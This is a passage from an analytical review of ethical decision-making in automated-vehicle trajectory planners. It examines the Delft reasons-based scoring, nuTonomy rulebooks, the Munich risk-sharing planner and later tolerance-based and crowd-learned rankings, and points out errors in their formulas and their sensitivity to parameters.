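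Suryana and colleagues doubt that a fixed order would work. They observe that the experts weighed reasons flexibly, and that the same reason could support opposite manoeuvres. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and another as a reason to pass. In the dissertation, Suryana also concludes that human reasons depend on context and do not behave like fixed values or isolated cost terms. The Delft team has also written software that scores possible paths in an overtaking scenario by weighting each reason, but Suryana and colleagues had not yet built their order of priority into it.

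## Scoring a manoeuvre by the people it affects

A planner has to compare an extra metre of room for the cyclist with an extra metre in the oncoming lane, or with ten seconds of the driver's time, so it needs more than a ranking such as "cyclist first". The Delft team wrote two programs that turn such reasons into numbers for a vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where it is not allowed to cross the centre line. One, a supervisor, checks how well the vehicle's current behaviour serves each person and triggers a new plan when a score falls too low. The other scores several candidate trajectories so that the planner can choose between them. Both work on top of an ordinary planner and controller, and so far the team has tested them only in simulation.

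### How the supervisor triggers an overtake

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) models three people with one reason each. The policymaker wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, the driver wants to arrive soon, and the cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably. At each time step, the program gives each person a score from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). A score stays at 1 up to a threshold and then decays exponentially.

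| Score | Stays at 1 while | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The vehicle is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
| Driver | The vehicle has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, or is now further away | e^(−0.2 × seconds over 10) |
| Cyclist's safety | The vehicle is more than 8 metres away | e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) |
| Cyclist's comfort | The vehicle has spent less than 5 seconds within 8 metres, or is now further away | e^(−0.2 × seconds over 5) |

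The program multiplies the two cyclist scores together. (The supervision paper prints the safety formula with its sign reversed, which would push the score above 1 as the car came closer. The follow-up paper corrects this, and the table uses the corrected form.)

When any person's score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path. It minimises a weighted sum of four penalties, for length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and use of areas that traffic rules prohibit. The last penalty is normally so high that the planner treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle. During replanning, the program can temporarily lower that penalty to make the lane available.

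In the simulation, a vehicle without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist the whole way, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds. The printed formula gives a similar figure of 11.8 seconds of close following. The planner then found a path through the oncoming lane, and the vehicle reached its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and all the scores returned to 1 once the vehicle was back in its lane.

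The driver's modelled impatience therefore made the vehicle cross the line. According to Suryana and colleagues, a low score only signals that the current plan may no longer reflect somebody's priorities, and they leave the choice among alternatives to later work. But the one response they describe is to lower the penalty for breaking the traffic rule, which in this scene already decides the conflict in the driver's favour.

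The policymaker's score would do little to stop this, because it falls to 0.7, the level that triggers a new plan, only when the vehicle is 1.8 metres over the line. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, as in the follow-up study, and the program measures from the vehicle's centre, a vehicle in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705. It could stay there indefinitely without the policymaker's score triggering a new plan, whereas the driver's score triggers one after less than 12 seconds behind a bicycle.

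A different problem is that the driver's score does not measure delay. The formula only counts time spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, so a vehicle that stayed 13 metres behind for the whole trip would make its driver just as late, but every score would remain at 1. The score relies on close following, which often goes together with delay, much as the image classifier relied on snow to detect wolves. A planner that optimised this score could therefore learn to stay farther back instead of reducing the delay.

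The paper's formal problem statement goes further and requires every score to stay at or above its threshold. Taken literally, this would rule out overtaking on a narrow road, since the cyclist's score drops below 0.7 as soon as the vehicle comes within about 6 metres. The vehicle could keep all three people satisfied only by following at more than 12 metres. In the simulation, however, the thresholds prompt a new plan but do not act as hard limits.

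### The scoring formula

The supervisor can show that a plan is going badly for someone, but not which alternative is better. For that, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a single score for each candidate trajectory T:

S(T) = B × Σᵢ wᵢ × (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T))

A trajectory is a series of vehicle positions at equal time steps, and at each step the program scores every reason from 0 to 1, much as the supervisor does. Fᵢⱼ is the average score for person i's reason j over the whole trajectory. αᵢⱼ is that reason's share of the person's total, and each person's shares add up to 1. The weight wᵢ is how much person i counts compared with the others, and these weights also add up to 1. The program then multiplies the overall total by B, a balance term that is 1 when everyone has the same weight and 0 when anyone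 on the list has a weight of zero.

Apart from B, this is a weighted sum and not a strict priority order, so a large enough gain for one person can outweigh a loss to another.

In the test scenario, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The policymaker, driver and cyclist again have one reason each, so every α is 1. Each person's weight is one third and B is 1, which makes the final score a plain average of three numbers. When the supervisor's score drops below 0.7, the planner produces four trajectories. The table shows whom each one favours according to the paper, how it did with equal weights, and which other weights make it win.

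| Trajectory | Whom it favours | Result with equal weights | Wins when the designer gives most weight to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | Driver | Highest score | Driver |
| Overtake with a medium gap | Driver and cyclist | In between | No region reported |
| Overtake with a large gap | Cyclist and driver | In between | Cyclist |
| Stay behind | Policymaker | Lowest score | Policymaker |

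An example using the printed formulas and invented timings shows why staying behind the cyclist scores so badly. Two vehicles each follow a 20-second trajectory that starts when the driver's score has just reached 0.7. The first stays close behind the cyclist throughout, so the policymaker's score averages 1, but the driver's score keeps decaying and averages only 0.17. The second gets clear of the cyclist after five seconds, four of which it spends in the middle of the oncoming lane. The driver's score averages 0.86, and the policymaker's still averages 0.94 because it drops only to 0.70 while the vehicle is over the line, which is a fifth of the time.

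Overtaking thus raises the driver's score by 0.69 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.06. Leaving the cyclist aside, a designer would have to give the policymaker nearly twelve times the driver's weight before the vehicle stayed behind. Much of this imbalance comes from averaging the scores over time. Even if every moment over the line scored zero, the policymaker's score would fall by only 0.20, and the policymaker would still need more than three times the driver's weight. In the dissertation, Suryana treats the average as one option among several and says the choice may depend on normative assumptions. It does here, because a brief violation lowers the average only slightly, however serious it is.

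### Equal weights and the experts' ranking

Most of the experts had ranked the cyclist first, and none had ranked the passenger first. With equal weights, the program selects the trajectory that Suryana and colleagues describe as favouring the driver, with limited concern for the cyclist and the policymaker. The program's scoring is consistent with the view of several experts that a cyclist may dislike having a car close behind. But the experts who favoured overtaking wanted the cyclist to have enough room, and the program selects the overtake that leaves the cyclist the least room.

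Raising the cyclist's weight makes the program put the cyclist first, and at some point it then selects the large-gap overtake. The ranking alone doesn't determine that point, because weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 both put the cyclist first but may select different trajectories. In the dissertation's conclusions, Suryana writes that the safety of vulnerable road users consistently received the highest weight in the scoring program. That does not match the experiment, which uses equal weights for its main result and then varies them.

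Suryana and colleagues tested a wide range of weights and plotted which trajectory won for each combination. The plot divides into regions, each with a single winner. A designer can change the weights within a region without any effect, but a tiny change near a boundary can switch the vehicle to another trajectory. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, the final conference version of the work, that everyday ethical decisions are highly sensitive to these weights.

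Some jumping is inevitable when a program has only four options, but that does not explain why the medium gap, the obvious compromise, has no region of its own. The reason is probably the shape of the penalties.

### Why the compromise loses

Suppose a vehicle passes the cyclist with a gap of 1 metre while it is 1 metre over the line, and the scoring program keeps the supervisor's threshold of 8 metres for the cyclist. Moving over by another metre lowers the policymaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67 and raises the cyclist's safety score from 0.25 to 0.30. With equal weights, the fall outweighs the rise, which would help to explain why the small gap scores higher overall.

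One more metre lowers the policymaker's score by 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the metre before, and raises the cyclist's by 0.07, compared with 0.05. Each further metre lowers the policymaker's score less and raises the cyclist's more, so if the cyclist's weight is high enough to make the first extra metre worthwhile, the later ones are too, and the vehicle should move over as far as it can. A medium gap is therefore never the best choice, whatever the weights. This follows from the exponential curves, not from what cyclists or policymakers think of compromises.

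The same curve means that the cyclist's safety score changes little when the car is dangerously close. At a gap of 1.5 metres, the distance that *The Highway Code* recommends at lower speeds, the score is 0.27. At half a metre it is 0.22, and if the car touched the cyclist it would be 0.20. (The planner and controller have separate measures against collisions.) Most of the decline happens between 8 metres and 2, where few cyclists would feel much difference in a passing car. A threshold of 8 metres may be reasonable for a car behind a cyclist, but the program also applies it to a car alongside, so every overtake on a road 7 metres wide falls inside it.

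### Value choices in the slopes

The constant 0.2 in each formula sets how steeply the score falls. It can affect the result as much as the weights, which explicitly set how much each person counts, even though it looks like a technical detail.

With a slope of 0.2 and distances in metres, a vehicle 1 metre over the centre line scores about 0.82 with the policymaker. At 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width, it scores about 0.50. If the designer changed the slope to 1, the scores would be 0.37 and 0.03. For small distances, the total falls by roughly the weight times the slope times the distance, so doubling the slope has almost the same effect as doubling the weight.

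Changing the cyclist's penalty can reverse the choice of gap even if the weights stay equal. If the threshold were 2 metres and the slope 1, the cyclist's safety score would be 0.37 at a gap of 1 metre and 1 at a gap of 2 metres. The extra metre would then raise the cyclist's score by 0.63 and lower the policymaker's by 0.15, so the wider pass would score much higher overall at that moment. Someone who inspected only the weights would see one third for each person in both cases and might conclude that both vehicles treated everyone alike.

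The program also uses the same constant, 0.2, for metres and seconds, so 1 second of waiting beyond the driver's limit lowers the driver's score as much as 1 metre over the line lowers the policymaker's. Neither paper argues that these are equally bad, and the equivalence would change if the team measured distance in feet without adjusting the constant.

Suryana and colleagues chose exponential curves partly because these are simple to compute. They also cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and take it to imply that perceived risk shifts quickly past a threshold. This argument is weak because the research concerns probabilities and doesn't show how a cyclist's satisfaction varies with distance. The choice of what to measure has better support. In a field test they cite, cyclists followed by a vehicle for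 a long time sped up and rode with less space to the side, which suggests that they felt unsafe.

The policymaker's penalty also involves a legal judgement, because it lowers the score for any position over the line, whether or not the law makes an exception. The British exception for slow cyclists would cover this pass, so a score for British legal compliance should stay at 1 throughout. Suryana and colleagues concede that police officers may instead regard compliance as all or nothing, in which case a score of 0.82 for crossing a solid line by a metre would make no sense to them.

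### Checking the balance term

The balance term is supposed to stop designers from leaving anybody out. Its printed formula is

B = [1 − √((1/n) Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²) / √(Σ(wᵢ*)²)] × min(wᵢ / wᵢ*)

Here n is the number of people and wᵢ* is person i's ideal weight, normally 1/n. The bracketed term falls as the weights move away from the ideal. The last factor is the smallest ratio of anyone's actual weight to their ideal weight, so B is zero if anyone's weight is zero.

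Suryana and colleagues report a balance of 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but their formula gives 0.404. The typical deviation from one third (the first square root) is 0.189 and the denominator is 0.577, so the bracket is 1 − 0.189/0.577, or 0.673. The smallest ratio is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, and 0.673 × 0.6 = 0.404. Leaving out the denominator gives the reported figure, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487. Either the printed formula or the calculation is wrong, and Suryana repeats both the formula and the figure in the dissertation.

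The error does not change which trajectory is chosen, but only because the balance term, B, depends on the weights and not on the trajectory. For any given weights, it multiplies all four scores by the same number. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict legal compliance may sometimes have to adjust the balance term as well as the weights to get a different decision. With this formula, adjusting the balance term would not change the decision unless it reduced every score to zero.

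A zero weight has a visible effect because all four trajectories then score zero and the program has no basis for choosing. A designer can avoid this by giving the cyclist a weight of 0.01. The scores will be very low, but the program will still choose a trajectory, with almost no regard for the cyclist. The plot of weights also shows higher scores where the weights are nearly equal because the balance term is designed to lower the scores everywhere else, so the plot is hardly evidence that balanced weights lead to better driving.

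The balance term also cannot protect people whom the designer never listed. In this example, the drivers queuing behind the vehicle have no weight, although several experts mentioned them, and an oncoming motorcyclist would have none either. The term guarantees that each of the three chosen people has some weight, but not that the vehicle responds to everyone whose reasons are relevant.

### Who should choose the numbers

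In these simulations, the researchers chose the people, weights, slopes and thresholds themselves, and they acknowledge that these choices are provisional. Suryana and colleagues say that their framework does not prescribe ethically appropriate weights or settle whether weights should change with the situation. They suggest basing the supervisor's thresholds on more empirical studies or learning them from human data. Suryana adds that the decay curves were chosen for conceptual clarity rather than fit to data, and that experiments should now estimate them.

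Experiments could improve parts of the model by measuring how uneasy cyclists feel at different gaps, and the results could probably replace the curve that barely distinguishes half a metre from a metre and a half. But experiments can't determine how much unease for a cyclist is worth ten seconds of a driver's time. Suryana accepts this, writing in the dissertation that setting thresholds, selecting and weighting reasons, and interpreting the scores all require normative judgement and expert oversight. The dissertation also recommends asking the public, for example through surveys where people choose between options with different trade-offs, because experts may not share the public's preferences.

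Suryana and colleagues propose that a regulator could use the scores during type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. A regulator could also work backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that would have led to that choice. But a heavy weight with a gentle slope can lead to the same choice as a light weight with a steep one, so the regulator would have to fix the slopes and thresholds itself, or at least require the manufacturer to disclose them.

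Suryana is more cautious in the dissertation and says the results do not support direct regulatory use. Such use would first require standard methods, large-scale validation, and agreement among institutions on how the scores should supplement existing approval procedures. The tests so far involve one vehicle, one cyclist and an empty oncoming lane. Suryana and colleagues also note that the supervisor's thresholds do not capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass on a hilly road or when traffic is approaching.

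Suryana holds developers responsible for the behavioural logic and assumptions they build into the automation, and regulators for specifying where vehicles may operate and which levels of automation are compatible with human attention. Under this division, the manufacturer is answerable for a slope of 0.2 even if a regulator has approved the weights. The programs implement only the tracking condition, and Suryana studies tracing separately, through interviews and a driving simulator. A log from the supervisor could show that the driver's score caused an overtake, but not who decided that twelve seconds behind a cyclist justified one.

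## Ranking rules or weighing risks inside the planner

The Delft programs add their scores to an ordinary planner from outside, but two other teams put value judgements into the planner itself. Engineers at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, ranked the rules of driving so that no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich estimated the danger to each road user and weighed it against speed and comfort. A strict ranking typically fails by holding a vehicle back over a risk too small to matter, and a weighted sum by letting it endanger a cyclist to save a passenger time. Researchers have since proposed fixes for both methods that make them much more alike.

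### Rules that measure how far a plan breaks them

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy used for its cars. A rule here is a function that takes a complete course of events, including everybody's movements, and returns a number for how badly those events violate the rule, with zero meaning full compliance.

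The choice of measure matters because a vehicle sometimes has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the rule returns 0 if the car always stays below it and 1 otherwise. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down doesn't lower that value. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a vehicle that can't avoid a collision at least brakes as hard as possible. Preferences for comfort and a short route can be written as rules in the same way.

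A rulebook is a set of such rules and a ranking of them, in which two rules may share a rank or be left unranked relative to each other. Plan X is at least as good as plan Y if, for every rule that X violates more than Y does, X violates some higher-ranked rule less. If every rule ranks either above or below every other rule, the ranking is a strict priority order.

### One overtake, two methods

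The vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist shows how a strict order and a weighted sum can differ. Suppose the planner's rules are to avoid collisions, stay inside the lane line and avoid delay, ranked in that order. The figures below are invented. The weighted sum adds 10 penalty points for each one-in-a-million chance of a collision, 5 for each metre over the line and 1 for each second of delay.

| Plan | Collision risk (chances in a million) | Distance over the line | Delay | Weighted total |
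|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 m | 60 s | 70 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 8 | 0 m | 5 s | 85 |
| Pass in the opposite lane | 2 | 2 m | 5 s | 35 |

Under the strict order, the vehicle stays behind because that plan has the lowest collision risk, and the planner never compares the other columns. It would stay behind even if the delay were an hour. Under the weighted sum, the vehicle passes in the opposite lane. This adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and takes the vehicle two metres over the line, but saves 55 seconds.

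Raising the penalty for breaking the law can produce a more dangerous overtake. Suppose the designer raises the penalty for crossing the line to 50 points a metre. The total for passing in the opposite lane is now 125 points, so the vehicle stays behind. Once the delay exceeds 75 seconds, however, the total for staying behind rises above 85 points, and the vehicle squeezes past inside the lane at eight times the collision risk of waiting.

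### What a local authority could add

Censi and colleagues wanted governments to be able to write part of the rulebook, with a shared base and additions for each region. So they looked for changes that never reverse a preference implied by the existing rulebook, and proved that three operations meet this condition.

A local authority can rank two rules that the base rules leave unranked. In one of nuTonomy's planning tests, a stationary car partly blocked the road. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed inside the lane and passed too close to the car. When the order was reversed, the path crossed the lane boundary. Both versions ranked "do not get blocked" above these two rules, so waiting behind the car was the least preferred option.

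An engineer can also merge rules of equal rank into one number, for instance by a weighted sum, so a rulebook's results may still depend on the constants in such sums. In another test, a stationary car obstructed a lane change before a junction, and changing the constant that traded turning against distance from the junction changed the path the planner selected.

Finally, anyone can add a new rule below all the existing ones, but in a full ranking that rule will rarely affect which plan the car chooses. It matters only when two plans tie on every rule above it, and exact ties are rare when rules measure metres and seconds. A town that wants cars to leave cyclists two metres of room therefore has to place that rule higher, and Censi and colleagues warn that this can destroy the existing order. The town would need the agreement of whoever wrote the rest of the ranking.

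Censi and colleagues, engineers writing about their own product, say that engineers should not choose the priorities involving safety and liability, which must be part of national and global regulations after an informed public debate. Other priorities can differ between manufacturers. In 2019 nuTonomy's software, written for level 4 driving in a limited area, had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

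### When fault outranks the severity of a crash

A ranking can also take account of who is to blame. Censi and colleagues tested this by giving the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both approaching slowly. The automated vehicle was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the researchers had limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. It therefore needed about 13 metres to stop and was bound to hit one of them.

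With a single rule against collisions, measured by speed at impact, the planner reacted to a vehicle driving against the traffic by swerving into the opposite lane, where it had slightly more room to brake and so crashed at a lower speed. The researchers then split the rule in two and put avoiding collisions that would be the planner's own fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle at a higher speed.

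One can defend the second choice, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and should not be hit by a car that swerved into their path. But the ranking makes the vehicle accept any increase in severity to avoid being at fault, which also suits a company worried about lawsuits. Censi and colleagues would leave a priority like this to the public.

### Risk as probability times harm

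The Munich planner has no ranked list of driving rules. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a road user as

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). They later published the work in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their university, TUM (2023), called it the first ethical algorithm that distributes levels of risk fairly and doesn't operate on an either/or principle.

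The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the likeliest path. The harm comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to American crash records, and it stands for the probability of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for people without such protection. Its main input is the sudden change in a road user's speed:

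Δv = (other party's mass / combined mass) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist while going 6 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 5.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the cyclist. It leaves out age, gender and other personal features, which the law in many countries also excludes.

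The planner generates many possible trajectories and, for each one, calculates every road user's risk at the moment when that risk is highest. It then scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress, selects the best one, and starts again a tenth of a second later.

### Four principles for sharing out the risk

The same total risk can fall on different people. Suppose one trajectory gives the occupants of the automated vehicle a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit, while another gives each of them 4. The average is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so a planner that minimises average risk picks the first. A planner that minimises inequality picks the second. Geisslinger and colleagues include both aims in the risk cost:

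risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × greatest harm − w_B × responsibility discount

The first term is called the Bayes principle. The second averages the differences in risk between pairs of road users. The third, the maximin principle, counts only the worst harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely. Multiplying probability by harm treats a 5 per cent chance of a minor injury as equal to a small enough chance of a fatal one, and the maximin term corrects for this.

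The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk faced by people who caused the danger. Each road user's share of responsibility is at least 0 and always below 1, and the planner subtracts that share of their risk from the cost. To detect rule-breaking, it calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner can assign the road user responsibility for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share because of their vehicles' mass, and a driver who runs into the car in front carries more.

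The preprint justifies the discount as fair to people who follow the rules and as a deterrent to pedestrians who might otherwise step out in front of automated vehicles, knowing the vehicles will stop. The discount is milder than nuTonomy's split rule, which ranks fault above any difference in severity. The discount reduces only the average-risk term, so the risk to a careless pedestrian still counts in full under the other two terms.

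But a vehicle can easily misjudge who is responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road because somebody is chasing them. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the planner, adds the case of a driver who swerves to avoid a third car that the automated vehicle's sensors can't see. In both cases, the planner would discount the safety of someone who did nothing wrong.

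The preprint's formula also has a flaw, because it divides the risks by the number of road users to get the average but does not divide the discount. In a scene with four road users, the formula as written would subtract twice as much for a person with a share of 0.5 as that person contributes to the average, so this part of the cost would fall as their risk rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner must never seek to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit, so the discount needs the same division.

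### What changed for vulnerable road users

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in countries including Germany, the United States and China. Some scenarios reproduced recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the automated vehicle. Assigning responsibility makes little sense in such traffic, so Geisslinger left the discount out of the test.

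The weights for the other three principles came from an online survey of 247 people. Participants answered nine questions about how to share risk between road users, without being told which road user they would be. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5 per cent for average risk, 34.7 per cent for greatest harm and 11.7 per cent for equality. The participants were not a representative sample, and their answers varied widely.

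The table shows the harm from all simulated collisions added together. "Everyone else" includes the vulnerable users.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | Everyone else | Vulnerable users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Three principles combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
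| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable users by 56 per cent compared with the selfish planner, and by 81 per cent compared with the one that ignored risk. More of the harm shifted to other vehicles than to the automated vehicle, although Geisslinger describes it as a shift from vulnerable users to the automated vehicle. Compared with the selfish planner, harm to the automated vehicle rose by 0.51, while harm to everyone else except vulnerable users rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23. About two thirds of the extra harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in an automated vehicle.

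Combining the principles also achieved little more than minimising average risk alone, which did almost as well for vulnerable users and slightly better overall. Equality alone protected vulnerable users best, though the survey participants gave it the least weight. The maximin principle, which is supposed to favour the worst-off, did badly on its own, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is.

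The results depend on the weights and on a small number of crashes. In the earlier preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the three principles equal weight. Compared with a selfish planner, the highest risks to vulnerable users were again clearly lower, but the harm to other road users in the simulated collisions was about the same. They attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small amount of accident data.

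The planner also calculates only risks that involve the automated vehicle itself, and only from what its own sensors detect. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses the Munich team's claim of fairness and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when minimising risk.

### How a slow scooter makes risk look cheap

In the invented overtake, a long enough delay tipped the weighted sum towards a dangerous pass. Geisslinger found the same behaviour in the Munich planner. In one simulation, the vehicle came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner accepted more risk the further the vehicle's speed fell below the target, and the vehicle pulled out to overtake.

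The remedy was to set a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any trajectory whose risk exceeds this limit, as long as another trajectory stays below it. With a limit of one in ten million, the same planner with the same weights stayed behind the scooter. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises risk. The limit therefore works like a rule ranked above the weighted sum.

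The planner worked only because it looked two seconds ahead. Geisslinger found that with a one-second horizon, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking and might enter situations whose risks it had not predicted.

Across the 2,000 scenarios, a limit of one in a hundred thousand reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter reduced it only to 12.73. According to Geisslinger, this is because driving slowly or stopping can cause collisions when other road users never react. Real drivers would usually brake for a stationary car, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect.

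### Tolerances for tiny risks

A strict ranking has the opposite problem, since no delay can outweigh even a tiny collision risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a tolerance:

violation = the larger of (risk − tolerance) and 0

All plans below the tolerance score zero, so the next rule decides between them. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the original rulebooks paper, also lets the designer choose how to measure each risk, for example by its average, its worst case or the chance that it occurs.

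A tolerance on the top rule may not be enough to change the vehicle's choice. In the invented overtake, a tolerance of three chances in a million makes staying behind and passing in the opposite lane equally acceptable on collisions. The planner then applies the lane-line rule, and the vehicle still stays behind. It overtakes only if the lane-line rule also has a tolerance of two metres, or if the law makes an exception for slow cyclists, as it does in Britain.

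Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much depends on these settings. A vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance one will step into the road. The ranking puts collision avoidance first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last.

| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Squared speed at impact | Other rules it breaks |
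|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Drive on, 1 m out of the lane | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the vehicle is letting them cross. If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the vehicle drives on. If the designer tolerates less, the vehicle brakes hard or moves over, depending on whether the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre. If the designer instead measures collision risk only by the worst possible impact and tolerates a squared speed of 200, the vehicle may slow gently, even though this makes a collision more likely. The rules are ranked the same way in every case. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for every choice of risk measure and tolerance.

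Tolerances also create a problem, because making a plan safer doesn't improve its ranking under that rule once it is below the limit. The planner therefore chooses a plan just under the limit over a perfectly safe one that takes a second longer. A designer could reduce this problem by repeating the collision rule, without a tolerance, further down the list.

A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), turns the idea into a planning algorithm. The algorithm takes the rules in order and keeps every plan that might still be the best. If some plans meet a rule's tolerance, it discards the others and moves to the next rule. If none does, it looks for the plans that exceed the tolerance by the least. Whenever the computing time runs out, it returns a plan and a proven limit on how far that plan falls short of the best one. The proof assumes that the designer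 knows how quickly each risk can change as the plan changes. Wongpiromsarn tests the algorithm on a simulated motorway merge, where one of the rules limits how hard the car behind has to brake. In the motorway example at the start, a penalty governed that braking.

### Learning a ranking from drivers' judgements

If tolerances and priorities are hard to set by argument, a designer can ask people what they consider reasonable. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of videos in which an automated vehicle handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Sixty-five people with plenty of driving experience in North America gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios.

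The researchers had experts write a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. It agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could compare. The best-known rival, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and learns from the data, reached 82.3 per cent. The median participant agreed with the overall preference only 84.1 per cent of the time, so these figures are not as low as they look. No model could do very well on the pairs that divided the crowd.

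In one pair, the vehicle hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest and a simpler learned model ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although about 14 per cent of the pairs included a collision. The rulebook got this pair right because it treated hitting a pedestrian as the most serious violation. A model can therefore match people's judgements better on average and still get the most serious cases wrong.

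In another pair, the vehicle either passed much too close to a car on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clear of the other car, so it selected the close pass. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the other option. Helou and colleagues suggest learning from such data how small a violation has to be before the planner may ignore it, a threshold that Wongpiromsarn leaves to the designer.

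The scenes contained no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. A survey of drivers also can't establish what justifies a manoeuvre. If respondents underestimate how much room a car should leave when passing a pedestrian, the learned tolerance will contain the same error.

Later studies have reused the method. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) asked 21 people to compare two trajectories in each of seven scenarios, and showed them only the simplified overhead view on which the software's ranking was based. This tests the ranking fairly but can't reveal what the simplified view leaves out.

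### Rankings that depend on the situation

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) went back to the Reasonable Crowd data with a larger rulebook. They collected 19 rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, and sorted them into seven groups so that people could rank whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they suggest moving progress above rules about the road layout.

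One fixed order of the groups agreed with the crowd on 80.9 per cent of the pairs. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent when the researchers fitted a separate order to each scenario, with the most safety-critical rules always on top. The higher figure is a best case, because they appear to have scored each order on the scenario they fitted it to. It still suggests that people do not apply one ranking everywhere, as Suryana and colleagues also concluded from their interviews.

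In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the vehicle. The standard order made the vehicle swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. Chang and colleagues infer that rules should distinguish between violations caused by the vehicle and those caused by others. The Munich responsibility discount and nuTonomy's split collision rule are based on much the same intuition.

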